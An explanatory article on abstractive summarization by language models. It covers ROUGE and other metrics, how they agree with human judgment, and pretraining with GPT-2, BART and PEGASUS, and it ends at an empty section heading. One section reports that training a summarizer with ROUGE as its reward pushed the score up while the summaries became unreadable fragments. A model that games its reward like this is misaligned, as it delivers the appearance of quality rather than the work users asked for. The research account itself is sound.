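# Abstractive summarization by language models when automatic metrics are weak

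## The task, its datasets, and why a summary has no answer key

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its main information. An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new wording, as people usually do. Extraction is easier because a copied sentence is nearly always grammatical and accurate, and *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) described the great majority of earlier work as extractive. Abstractive systems became common with neural networks that read one text and generate another. Today's abstractive systems are large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word.

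Summarization has also attracted researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI chose it as a test case in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), partly because they thought the quality of a summary was hard to measure without asking humans.

A BBC report on a plane accident illustrates what rewording involves. The article places the accident on a beach at Caparica, south-west of Lisbon, and cites the National Maritime Authority as saying that a middle-aged man and a young girl died because they could not get out of the plane's way. Further down, it mentions the emergency landing and video of a small recreational plane standing on the sand. An extractive program limited to one sentence would probably choose the Maritime Authority's, which includes the deaths but not the country or the emergency.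 In the BBC's own one-line summary, which covers all three, a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. Its writer called the girl a "child" and the recreational plane a "light aircraft", and combined facts that appear several sentences apart.

### Three datasets

To train and test abstractive programs, researchers needed hundreds of thousands of texts with summaries. They could not commission that many, so they looked for writing on the web that already served as a summary. The human-written summary in such a dataset is called the reference summary. Researchers use reference summaries to train a program, and evaluators then compare the program's output against them.

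| Dataset | Source texts | Who wrote the references | Pairs | Source length | Summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | News articles | The sites' journalists, as bullet points | about 312,000 | 781 tokens on average | 56 tokens on average |
| XSum | BBC articles | Usually the article's author, as an opening sentence | 226,711 | 431 words on average | 23 words on average |
| Reddit TL;DR (2020 version) | Forum posts | The person who posted | 123,169 | at most 512 tokens | 24 to 48 tokens |

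(A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model handles text.)

CNN/DailyMail began as a reading-comprehension dataset. Both news sites put a few bullet points beside each article, and in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) turned these into questions. They blanked out one name in a bullet point and had a program fill it in from the article. For example, the program had to name the producer who would not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson. A year later, Ramesh Nallapati and colleagues used the complete bullet points as a multi-sentence summary of each article, and the dataset became the field's standard benchmark.

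Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) thought that existing datasets favored copying, so in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* they introduced XSum, a dataset in which copying would fail. They took BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, removed the introductory sentence from each, and used it as the reference summary. About 83 percent of the two-word sequences in these references appear nowhere in the article, compared with about 54 percent for CNN and the Daily Mail.

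TL;DR stands for "too long; didn't read", the label Reddit users put on the short version they append to a long post. They are amateurs summarizing their own affairs, often in a hurry. One young man summarized several paragraphs about his nerves as "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", and then asked what to bring. Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million posts and filtered them heavily. Roughly two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships, and they acknowledged that this is a narrow range of subjects for training a general summarizer.

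They preferred Reddit to the news because of a baseline called lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article. On CNN/DailyMail, lead-3 scored 40.3 on one version of ROUGE, the standard automatic score, which counts the words a summary shares with the reference. The best abstractive model of See and colleagues scored 39.5. Two years later Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, compared 13 published models, and the best beat lead-3 by little more than one point. Journalists put the news first, which explains much of lead-3's success. When the same team asked people to mark the most important sentences in 100 articles, nearly 60 percent of the selections fell in the first third of the article.

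Human raters also preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports average ratings of 6.23 out of 7 for lead-3 and 5.54 for the references. Lead-3 summaries are about half as long again, which helps their ratings, but the estimate for lead-3 after adjusting for length was still 5.68. Some of the references were poor. A program that imitated these references perfectly would do no better with readers than one that copied three sentences. On XSum, copying the article's first remaining sentence gets a word-overlap score of only 16.3. Extractive baselines also did badly with raters on TL;DR, so a model had to do some summarizing to succeed there.

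### What a model learns from

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that did come next, and adjusts the network so that the right token gets a higher probability the next time. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

loss = −log P(actual next token)

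The loss on a token is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, can use nearly any text. Stiennon and colleagues pretrained their models on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure on pairs of source texts and reference summaries. For Reddit, the researchers gave the model the forum name, title and post, followed by the label "TL;DR:", and trained it to predict the summary the poster had written. In both phases, the model learns to imitate what people wrote.

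Stiennon and colleagues point out, though, that the penalty does not distinguish a serious error, such as making up a fact, from a minor one, such as picking the less expected of two synonyms. An early network that See and colleagues trained in this way had trouble with the rare word "thwart" in an article about Nigeria's new president, who was confident of thwarting criminals. It replaced the word with "destabilize" and wrote that the new administration would destabilize Nigeria's economy.

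In a preference comparison, a rater, meaning anyone who scores or compares summaries, reads a source and two summaries of it and chooses the better one. Stiennon and colleagues had raters answer on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. Researchers can use these choices to rank two systems. They can also train a second model to predict raters' preferences, then train the summarizer to score well on that model. None of this requires anyone to write a reference summary, and the preferred summary doesn't have to resemble one a person wrote.

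### Many right answers

Unlike an arithmetic test, a summary has no answer key, because too many different summaries of the same text are acceptable. CNN/DailyMail articles average 39 sentences, and there are 9,139 ways to choose three sentences out of 39. Most of these selections would make a bad summary, but many would not, and different wordings add more options. See and colleagues give the example of a CNN story about smugglers who offer migrants discounts for bringing more passengers. The reference summary is that an investigation has uncovered the business inside a smuggling ring. "Smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would work just as well, but it has no words in common with the reference.

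Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *SQuALITY*, measured how much good answers can differ. They hired writers to read science-fiction stories and had four of them answer each question about a story, such as what a fictional Crime Prevention Association is and does. Although answering the same question should limit the differences, two answers shared on average only a third of their words and under nine percent of their two-word sequences. For comparison, answers about two unrelated stories share a fifth of their words. Raters later gave a sample of the human answers an average of 91 out of 100 for overall quality, so bad writing does not explain the differences. A single model's summaries also vary. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) collected more than 28,000 summaries from three language models by running them repeatedly on unchanged inputs, and found that the variation between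 runs altered how evaluation metrics behaved.

Readers also want different things from a summary, because what they consider important depends on what they already know and expect. To test how much this matters, Kryściński and colleagues had five people summarize each of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and mark the sentences they had drawn on. In one condition the writers covered whatever they considered most important, and in the other they had to answer three given questions about the article.

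When the writers were free to choose what to include, they hardly agreed. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, of which 5.4 were used by at least one writer. At least three of the five writers agreed on 0.63 sentences per article, and all five agreed on 0.03, or about three sentences across all 100 articles. With the questions, these averages rose to 1.39 and 0.25.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement, because news articles repeat facts and two writers can take the same fact from different sentences. One article in the study, about an auction of the letters from Yankee Stadium, gives the estimated price twice. But repetition would affect both conditions, and the questions still more than doubled the agreement. The printed summaries of the auction story show the same pattern. Both examples written with questions to answer mention that the letters did not sell, who owned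 them and when they had hung over the stadium, while one writer without questions spent a sentence on the other memorabilia for sale.

Kryściński and colleagues concluded that a single reference per document leaves the task underconstrained. The reference answers a question that one person had in mind, and the dataset doesn't include that question. A model trained on such pairs has to infer it, and scoring against the same pairs penalizes the model for inferring a different one. Agreement between annotators remained low even when they were given questions, which suggests that better instructions would solve only part of the problem.

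Length is also a matter of judgment. A longer summary covers more but condenses less, and no fact about the text settles where to stop. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters a list of six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, with more weight on those near the top. They also warned that there are no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another.

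One of their comparisons concerns a bride-to-be who is dreading shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, her future mother-in-law is coming along, and her bridal party is a mess. One summary mentions both the dress and the bridal party, but describes her as doubting whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite says. The other is entirely accurate, but it mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law and leaves out most of the post. Four raters chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. It is hard to call either side mistaken, though the researchers picked this case from ten disputed ones to show the conflict, so it isn't evidence of how often raters split.

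### Three ways to check, and their price

Comparing a summary with a reference by computer is by far the cheapest way to check it. Lin (2004) introduced the *ROUGE* score because grading by hand was so slow. Grading summaries on a few simple qualities, at the scale of the evaluations then run under US government sponsorship, would take over 3,000 hours. Lin knew that a text may have several good summaries and let users supply several references, but the large scraped datasets mostly have one per text. Commissioning references is expensive. Wang and colleagues paid about $6 per reference, and kept the cost that low only by having each writer produce five summaries of a story after reading it for 20 to 40 minutes.

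Comparing two summaries requires no reference summary, but the judge must have read the source. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and raters spent thousands of hours on their training set. They usually had only one person judge each pair so that they could cover more material. This work is much more expensive when the sources are long. When Wang and colleagues had people score fifteen summaries of one story, they paid each person $8 for the scoring and another $8 for reading the story if the person had not already read it. Comparisons also measure only relative quality, so the better of two summaries may still be bad.

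Verifying each claim against the source is the slowest and most exact of the three. *Averaging Bias* (2026) counts a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. A summary can be factual, meaning true in the world, without being faithful, for example if it adds a correct date from outside the article. The distinction is not always clear in practice, and the instructions for raters in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) allow credible outside references for general knowledge that the source takes for granted.

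In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), two annotators checked each summary sentence, and they spent the most time finding the relevant passages in the document. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) removed that search by showing people a claim with only the passages cited for it. The study paid them $30 an hour rather than per item, because it measured how long verification takes and paying per item would have rewarded haste. Even a perfect check of this kind misses omissions, so the summary about the mother-in-law would pass it.

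Comparison with a reference was the only inexpensive check that researchers could run on every new model, but it is also the check that suffers most because a text can have many good summaries. Researchers are still looking for a dependable replacement. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) tested 14 automatic metrics on seven datasets and found that no conventional metric tracked human judgment reliably across subjects and lengths. Groups of language models acting as judges did better, while single models did much worse on long documents than on short ones.

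Progress in machine learning usually means improving on a metric that everyone trusts. Summarization had no such metric, but the summaries still improved. By 2020, raters preferred summaries from OpenAI's best model to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. Whatever the models learned about good summaries came from the human writing they imitated or from the human judgments researchers trained them on, and it is not obvious how much came from each.

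## How ROUGE scores a summary and how far it agrees with people

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of scores, and papers usually report three of them. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a candidate summary shares with the reference summary, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words found in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

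Each of these scores has three versions:

precision = matches ÷ total in the candidate

recall = matches ÷ total in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The total is the number of words for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and the number of word pairs for ROUGE-2. A word that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts as one match. Recall alone favors long summaries, because extra words can add matches but never remove any, while precision favors short ones. F1 is high only if both are high. Researchers often multiply the scores by 100, so a gain of one point is a gain of 0.01 on the original scale.

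Suppose the reference summary is "The bank sued the insurer over unpaid claims." It has eight words, which form seven neighboring pairs. Three candidates would get these F1 scores:

| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer sued the bank over unpaid claims. | No | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| The bank sued the insurer. | Yes | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| A lender took its insurance company to court for refusing to pay. | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

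The false candidate reverses who sued whom, but it has the same eight words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is perfect. It also keeps five of the seven word pairs, losing only "bank sued" and "insurer over". Its longest common subsequence with the reference has six words: "the", "sued", "the", "over", "unpaid" and "claims". The short candidate has perfect precision, but its ROUGE-1 recall is only 5/8 because it leaves out the reason for the lawsuit. The paraphrase reports the same event but shares no words with the reference. Many ROUGE programs can strip word endings before counting, which would make "insurer" match "insurance", but that only raises the paraphrase's ROUGE-1 to 0.10.

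ROUGE can also score a false summary above a correct one when the texts are longer. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) gives the example of a summary in which Apollo 11 goes to Mars. It keeps most of the reference's phrases, so it outscores a correct summary that has "moon rocks" where the reference has "lunar samples".

### Why ROUGE looked good in 2004

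Lin tested ROUGE on data from the 2001 to 2003 Document Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations sponsored by the US government. Human judges had scored how much of a reference summary's content each system's summary covered. Lin calculated each system's average judges' score and average ROUGE score, then the Pearson correlation between the two averages across systems. The correlation is 1 if the averages lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

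For 100-word summaries of single news articles, ROUGE-2 with one reference had a correlation with human judgments of 0.84 across the 12 systems of 2001 and 0.99 across the 14 systems of 2002. Using three references raised the 2001 figure to 0.87. Lin acknowledged that correlations in the high 0.90s were difficult to reach for summaries that combined several articles. Still, these were good results for a score that takes almost no computation.

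The data suited ROUGE in several ways. The judges scored coverage of a reference, which is close to what ROUGE counts, so the correlations are little evidence of whether ROUGE can detect false or badly written summaries. Most systems at the time were extractive, so they seldom reversed who sued whom and could not produce a good summary in entirely new words. The systems also varied a lot in quality, which made them easier to rank. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 study of data from the successor evaluations, the Text Analysis Conference. That study found that ROUGE agreed less with people when only the best systems were compared.

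### Sixteen neural systems

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, repeated this kind of test on neural models. They collected the outputs of 16 models from 2017 to 2019 on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- coherence: whether the sentences build on one another
- consistency: whether the source supports the summary's facts
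- fluency: whether the individual sentences are well formed
- relevance: whether the summary selects the important content

The researchers then calculated 14 automatic metrics. For those that need reference summaries, they used 11 per article: the original bullet points and ten summaries that Kryściński and colleagues had commissioned.

To compare a metric with the experts, they used a system-level correlation, which asks how closely the metric's ranking of whole systems matches the human ranking. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of systems and checks whether the metric and the humans put the same one ahead. If there are no ties, the formula is:

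tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

For example, four systems make six pairs. If the metric's ranking matches the human ranking on five pairs and differs on one, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random guessing gives about 0.

| Metric | Relevance | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
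| ROUGE-1 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| SummaQA | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

A tau of 0.41 for relevance means that ROUGE-1 and the experts ordered about 71 percent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. ROUGE-L and the experts agreed on about 54 percent of pairs for coherence. Both results used 11 references instead of the usual one, which gave ROUGE an advantage.

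ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 did best on consistency, which is odd because a swapped subject hardly affects them. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the reason is how much the models copied. The last row of the table supports this, since the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article, a measure that uses no reference, predicted consistency better than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 did. Copying keeps a summary faithful, and it probably also raises the overlap with references that borrow phrases from the same article. If so, ROUGE should be much less useful for checking facts once models reword freely.

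ROUGE scores and expert ratings disagree widely on some systems. The abstractive model Bottom-Up scored 41.2 on ROUGE-1 and lead-3 scored 39.9, but the experts rated lead-3 higher on all four qualities, including coherence (4.16 against 2.73) and relevance (4.14 against 3.38).

The references are part of the problem. Like the raters in Stiennon and colleagues' study, the experts rated the original CNN/DailyMail references below lead-3, giving them only 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. One reference, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends by inviting the reader to click for the latest Manchester United news. A summary would need to include this invitation to get a perfect ROUGE score.

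### When the systems are close

Researchers mostly need a metric to tell whether a new system is slightly better than the last, and seldom to tell a very good system from a very bad one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked at 23 papers from 2020 and 2021 that proposed new summarizers and tested them on CNN/DailyMail. The top two models in each paper differed by an average of 0.49 ROUGE-1 points, and only one paper had a gap of more than a point.

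Deutsch and colleagues therefore recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems with similar scores. They also averaged each system's ROUGE scores over the full test set of 11,490 articles, as researchers do when they publish results, whereas earlier studies had used only the 100 articles with human ratings. This made the estimates of the correlation more precise. With only the 100 articles, the 95 percent confidence interval for ROUGE-2's correlation with human ratings on the SummEval data ran from −0.09 to 0.84.

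The human rankings came from the relevance ratings in SummEval and from a second dataset, REALSumm, which Bhandari and colleagues had collected for 25 systems. Over all pairs of systems, the correlation of ROUGE-1 with the human ranking was 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. For pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points of each other, it fell to 0.08 and 0.0. ROUGE was therefore close to useless for gaps of the size that researchers usually publish.

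Only about a fifth of the 120 pairs formed by SummEval's 16 systems are that close. A tau of 0.08 on these 24 pairs means that about 13 are in the right order and 11 in the wrong one, so a few different ratings would change it noticeably. The human ratings may also be too noisy to separate such similar systems, so some of ROUGE's apparent errors could be the raters' errors. Deutsch and colleagues call their figures the best estimates possible with the available data.

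Deutsch and colleagues also found that ROUGE ranks systems correctly when their scores differ by 5 to 10 points, and that most of its positive correlation with human judgments comes from these easy pairs. Many small gains over several years therefore probably added up to better summaries, even though a single gain of half a point was weak evidence. They compare this to stochastic gradient descent, a training method whose individual steps are noisy but move in the right direction on average.

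### Two more comparisons with human judgment

ROUGE looked better in REALSumm itself. Bhandari and colleagues broke each reference into short facts, about 10.5 on average, and had crowd workers mark which of them each summary contained. In one example, a reference about Bayern Munich's 6-1 win over Porto was split into 13 facts, and a summary by BART, a pretrained model from 2019, contained seven of them. The summary also named the stadium, but it got no credit for that because the reference did not mention it.

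By this measure, ROUGE-2 was the best of eight metrics on CNN/DailyMail, both for abstractive systems alone and for all systems together. It beat newer metrics that had been better on the Text Analysis Conference data of 2008 and 2009. Its correlation with human judgments stayed high even among the top few abstractive systems. But when extractive and abstractive systems were ranked together, every metric correlated less with human judgments as the comparison narrowed to the best systems.

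The judges in REALSumm counted facts from the reference, as Lin's judges had done, so their scores probably favor ROUGE. A summary with different but equally important facts would get low scores from both the judges and ROUGE. This may help explain why Deutsch and colleagues found a higher overall correlation on REALSumm than on SummEval, where experts judged relevance against the article. The results for close pairs were poor on both datasets.

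Wang and colleagues tested something harder in their study of science-fiction stories, namely whether ROUGE can tell good individual summaries from bad ones. Raters scored 200 summaries by two models and 100 by people for overall quality. These are the Pearson correlations with their ratings:

| Metric | Model summaries only | Human summaries only | All summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
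| ROUGE-2 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The human summaries were much better than the models' and also had somewhat higher ROUGE scores. Pooling the two groups therefore gives a strong correlation between ROUGE and the raters' scores, even though ROUGE is almost uninformative about quality within either group. The gap between the groups was also much smaller on ROUGE than in the ratings. Raters gave the better model an average of 27.9 out of 100 and the human summaries 91.3, while their ROUGE-1 scores were 41.5 and 46.6.

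Having four references per question did not help. The usual method scores a summary against each reference and keeps the highest score, and these scores were close together. The study shows that a high correlation on a mixed set may come entirely from an obvious difference between two groups. It included only two models, both weak, so it can't show how ROUGE would rank a larger field.

### Training a model to maximize ROUGE

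All of these studies applied ROUGE to finished summaries. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used it as a training signal. They started with a network trained by imitation on CNN/DailyMail, then trained it further using ROUGE-L as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to earn a higher reward.

For each article, the program generated two summaries. It drew one at random from the model's probabilities and built the other by choosing the most probable word at every step. It then scored both against the reference and used this loss:

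loss = (ROUGE-L of the most-probable-word summary − ROUGE-L of the random summary) × log P(random summary)

Lowering the loss made the random summary's words more probable if it scored higher and less probable if it scored lower. The researchers also trained a third version on a mix of this loss and the ordinary imitation loss. Five crowd workers rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

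| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries. The summaries were also less relevant, so the model had not simply traded style for content. This is an early example of over-optimization, in which a score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

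One of the articles was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only model's summary began with two good sentences copied from the article, followed by fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It ended with a string of periods and the words "In" and "And". This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's. Fragments barely lower precision if their words are in the reference, and ROUGE does not penalize bad grammar. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, nearly all summaries ran to the maximum length, and many stopped mid-sentence.

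The mixed version fixed this. Its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores were lower than those of the reward-only model, but raters preferred it to both alternatives. The imitation loss heavily penalizes text that people would be unlikely to write, which ROUGE fails to do. Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, left the reward-only scores out of their comparison because the summaries were hard to read. Stiennon and colleagues later found that optimizing ROUGE less strongly, by only picking the sample with the highest score, also has limits.

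### Matching meanings and answering questions

One way to improve on ROUGE is to match meanings instead of exact words. BERTScore uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. It pairs each word in the summary with the most similar word in the reference and combines the similarities into precision, recall and F1. In the lawsuit example, "lender" would get partial credit for matching "bank". The false version would probably still score well, since all its words have close matches in the reference.

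In the SummEval comparison, BERTScore was about level with ROUGE-1 on relevance and far worse on consistency. Deutsch and colleagues got a much better relevance result for BERTScore, 0.77, when they used the whole test set, but it dropped to 0.42 on the fifth of SummEval pairs with the closest scores. ROUGE-1 got only 0.08 on those pairs, but BERTScore would still put about three in ten of them in the wrong order.

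Question-answering metrics check content more directly. QAEval generates questions from the reference and measures how many of them a program can answer correctly from the summary. SummaQA, which needs no reference, blanks out names in the source and tests whether a program can fill them in after reading the summary. Questions can in principle catch the swap in the lawsuit example, because "Who sued?" has a different answer in the false version. But on SummEval, SummaQA's correlation with consistency was 0.60, almost the same as ROUGE-2's, and its correlation with relevance was only 0.22. Deutsch and colleagues found that QAEval, too, did much worse on pairs of similar systems. More recently, many researchers have used language models as judges.

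### ROUGE in 2025 and 2026

*NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that by 2010 the field expected summarization papers to use ROUGE. ROUGE is still the most common metric. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed summarization papers from recent proceedings of three leading language-technology conferences and found that 79 percent used ROUGE and 44 percent used BERTScore, the second most common reference-based metric. For speech summarization, *Summarizing Speech* (2025) found that the use of metrics other than ROUGE grew from 2020 to 2024 and leveled off in 2025, by which time model judges had become the second most used method.

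Researchers disagree on which variant of ROUGE to report. *Query-Focused Extractive Summarization for Sentiment Explanation* (2025) calls ROUGE the de facto standard but lists earlier studies that recommend different variants. It chose the variant whose scores differed most between experiments, on the theory that larger differences in score reflect differences in quality. This argument is weak because scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to quality.

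*STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) still uses ROUGE to evaluate a system that writes whole survey articles. The system's ROUGE-1 recall was 0.448, compared with 0.419 for a competing system, but its outputs were also longer. Extra length correlated with gains in F1 at 0.67 for ROUGE-1 and 0.39 for ROUGE-2, which suggests that length accounts for part of the improvement.

ROUGE has remained in use partly because it is simple, takes little compute, and is reproducible and easy to adapt to other languages. But *References Matter* shows how much a ranking can depend on whose reference is in the dataset. The researchers scored each of the 11 human summaries of every SummEval article against the other ten. The highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of the same article differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average, while the outputs of all the systems spanned less than 20. The two ranges use different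 sets of references, so the comparison is rough. When the researchers ranked the systems repeatedly with different single references, the ROUGE rankings often disagreed. ROUGE needed five to ten references to produce rankings as stable as BERTScore's were with one.

Automatic metrics agree even less with people on summaries by current models. Readers had already liked GPT-3's prompted news summaries despite their low ROUGE scores. For *References Matter*, three raters scored summaries that four newer language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, wrote of 48 documents from 12 genres. The automatic metrics correlated weakly or not at all with these ratings. Adding references had helped with the older systems, but here it made no difference or slightly reduced the agreement.

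## How pretrained models learned to summarize by imitating text

Researchers got better summaries without first finding a better metric than ROUGE. From 2019, they pretrained the best systems on large amounts of ordinary text, which includes many summaries. Scientific papers begin with abstracts, news stories follow their headlines, and forum users end long posts with "TL;DR" and a short version. A model predicts the words after "TL;DR" better if it has identified what the post was about, even though nothing in the training data labels these words as a summary.

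*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) made this argument more formally. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but computes it only on the tokens of the desired output, such as the summary. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would therefore also predict summaries as well as possible, without any fine-tuning. No real model predicts text that well, and in preliminary experiments the OpenAI team found that models learned tasks much more slowly by predicting general text than from labeled examples. They speculated that a large enough model would still begin to learn tasks from the demonstrations in its training text.

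They tested this with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its training text came from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had found worthwhile. Its translation results suggest how few demonstrations may be enough. The team had removed non-English pages, so only about 10 megabytes of the 40 gigabytes of text were in French, including some sentences quoted with their English meaning. GPT-2 still translated French into English better than several systems designed to learn translation without paired examples, though much worse than the best of them.

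To test summarization, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of CNN/DailyMail articles, had GPT-2 generate 100 tokens, and kept the first three sentences of the output. They also ran the test without that cue.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up (trained on the dataset) | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
| Lead-3 | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
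| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

Removing the cue lowered the average score by 6.4 points, presumably because GPT-2 then continued the article instead of summarizing it. A few characters of text were enough to change the kind of writing it produced. Even with the cue, GPT-2 barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article. The researchers thought its output looked like summaries but often focused on the later parts of the article and confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. They called the results rudimentary and far from usable.

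ROUGE probably made GPT-2 look worse than it was in some ways. Fabbri and colleagues had experts rate summaries by a zero-shot GPT-2 model, which had not been trained on the dataset. The experts gave it 3.63 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 2.73 for Bottom-Up, but only 3.40 for consistency with the source, compared with 4.25 for Bottom-Up. GPT-2 had learned to write connected prose that resembled a summary, but it was much less reliable about the facts.

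### BART and PEGASUS

GPT-2 learned only to continue text. BART, which Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, developed at Facebook AI, learns to repair it. The model has two parts. An encoder reads the whole input, so it can interpret each word using the words on both sides. A decoder then generates the output one token at a time, drawing on both the encoder's result and the tokens it has already generated. Pretraining works as follows:

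1. The program takes a passage from 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text.
2. It removes spans of text, about three tokens long on average, until 30 percent of the tokens are gone. It puts a single blank in place of each span, however long the span was, and then shuffles the sentences.
3. The encoder reads the damaged passage, and the decoder has to generate the original, with the usual loss on each token.

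For example, the passage "The bank sued the insurer over unpaid claims. The trial begins in May." might become "The trial ____ May. The bank ____ over unpaid claims." To restore the original, the model must work out which sentence came first, how many words are missing and what they could be. Fine-tuning uses the same network, with an undamaged article as the input and the reference summary as the output. Lewis and colleagues point out that the two tasks are closely related, since both take information from the input and rearrange it.

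They compared several kinds of damage using smaller models, and measured each model's perplexity on CNN/DailyMail references after fine-tuning. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The model pretrained to both fill blanks and reorder sentences scored 5.41, compared with 5.83 for filling blanks alone and 7.89 for reordering alone. A model pretrained only to continue text, like GPT-2, scored 6.56.

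The full-size BART reached 45.1 ROUGE-1 on XSum, about six points above the best earlier system. On CNN/DailyMail it reached 44.2, less than a point above the best earlier system. Going by what Deutsch and colleagues found about the size of ROUGE differences, only the XSum gain is good evidence of better summaries.

Lewis and colleagues also printed summaries of news articles published after they had collected the pretraining data. One article reported that fish protect coral reefs off Fiji by eating algae. BART's one-sentence summary correctly connected this to global warming, but attributed the study to the journal *Science*, which the source did not support. Another article was about power cuts by the utility PG&E. BART correctly added that they were in California, which it must have learned in training. It also wrote that "millions of customers" had lost power, but the figure in the printed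 excerpt is nearly 800,000. A model trained to fill gaps with plausible words can evidently add true or false details in the same way.

PEGASUS, another model from 2019, has a pretraining task that is even closer to summarization. Its designers removed whole sentences from a document and trained the model to generate them from the sentences that remained. To choose important sentences, they scored each one by its ROUGE overlap with the rest of the document and removed the highest-scoring ones. A sentence that shares many words with the rest probably repeats or draws together information found elsewhere in the document, so it can serve as a summary without anyone having to write one. ROUGE was thus used to choose the training material and later to score the results. But even an important sentence usually contains some facts that appear nowhere else in the document, and the model can only guess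 these.

Pretraining of this kind greatly reduces the number of reference summaries a model needs. *Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer* (2019) fine-tuned a pretrained language model on only 3,000 CNN/DailyMail examples, one percent of the training set, and got 13.1 on ROUGE-2. This was below the lead-3 baseline but well above the 2.3 that networks combining a pretrained encoder with a pretrained decoder got from the same examples. The study attributes the difference to pretraining having covered every part of the single model, including the part that attends to the source.

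### What the likelihood objective leaves out

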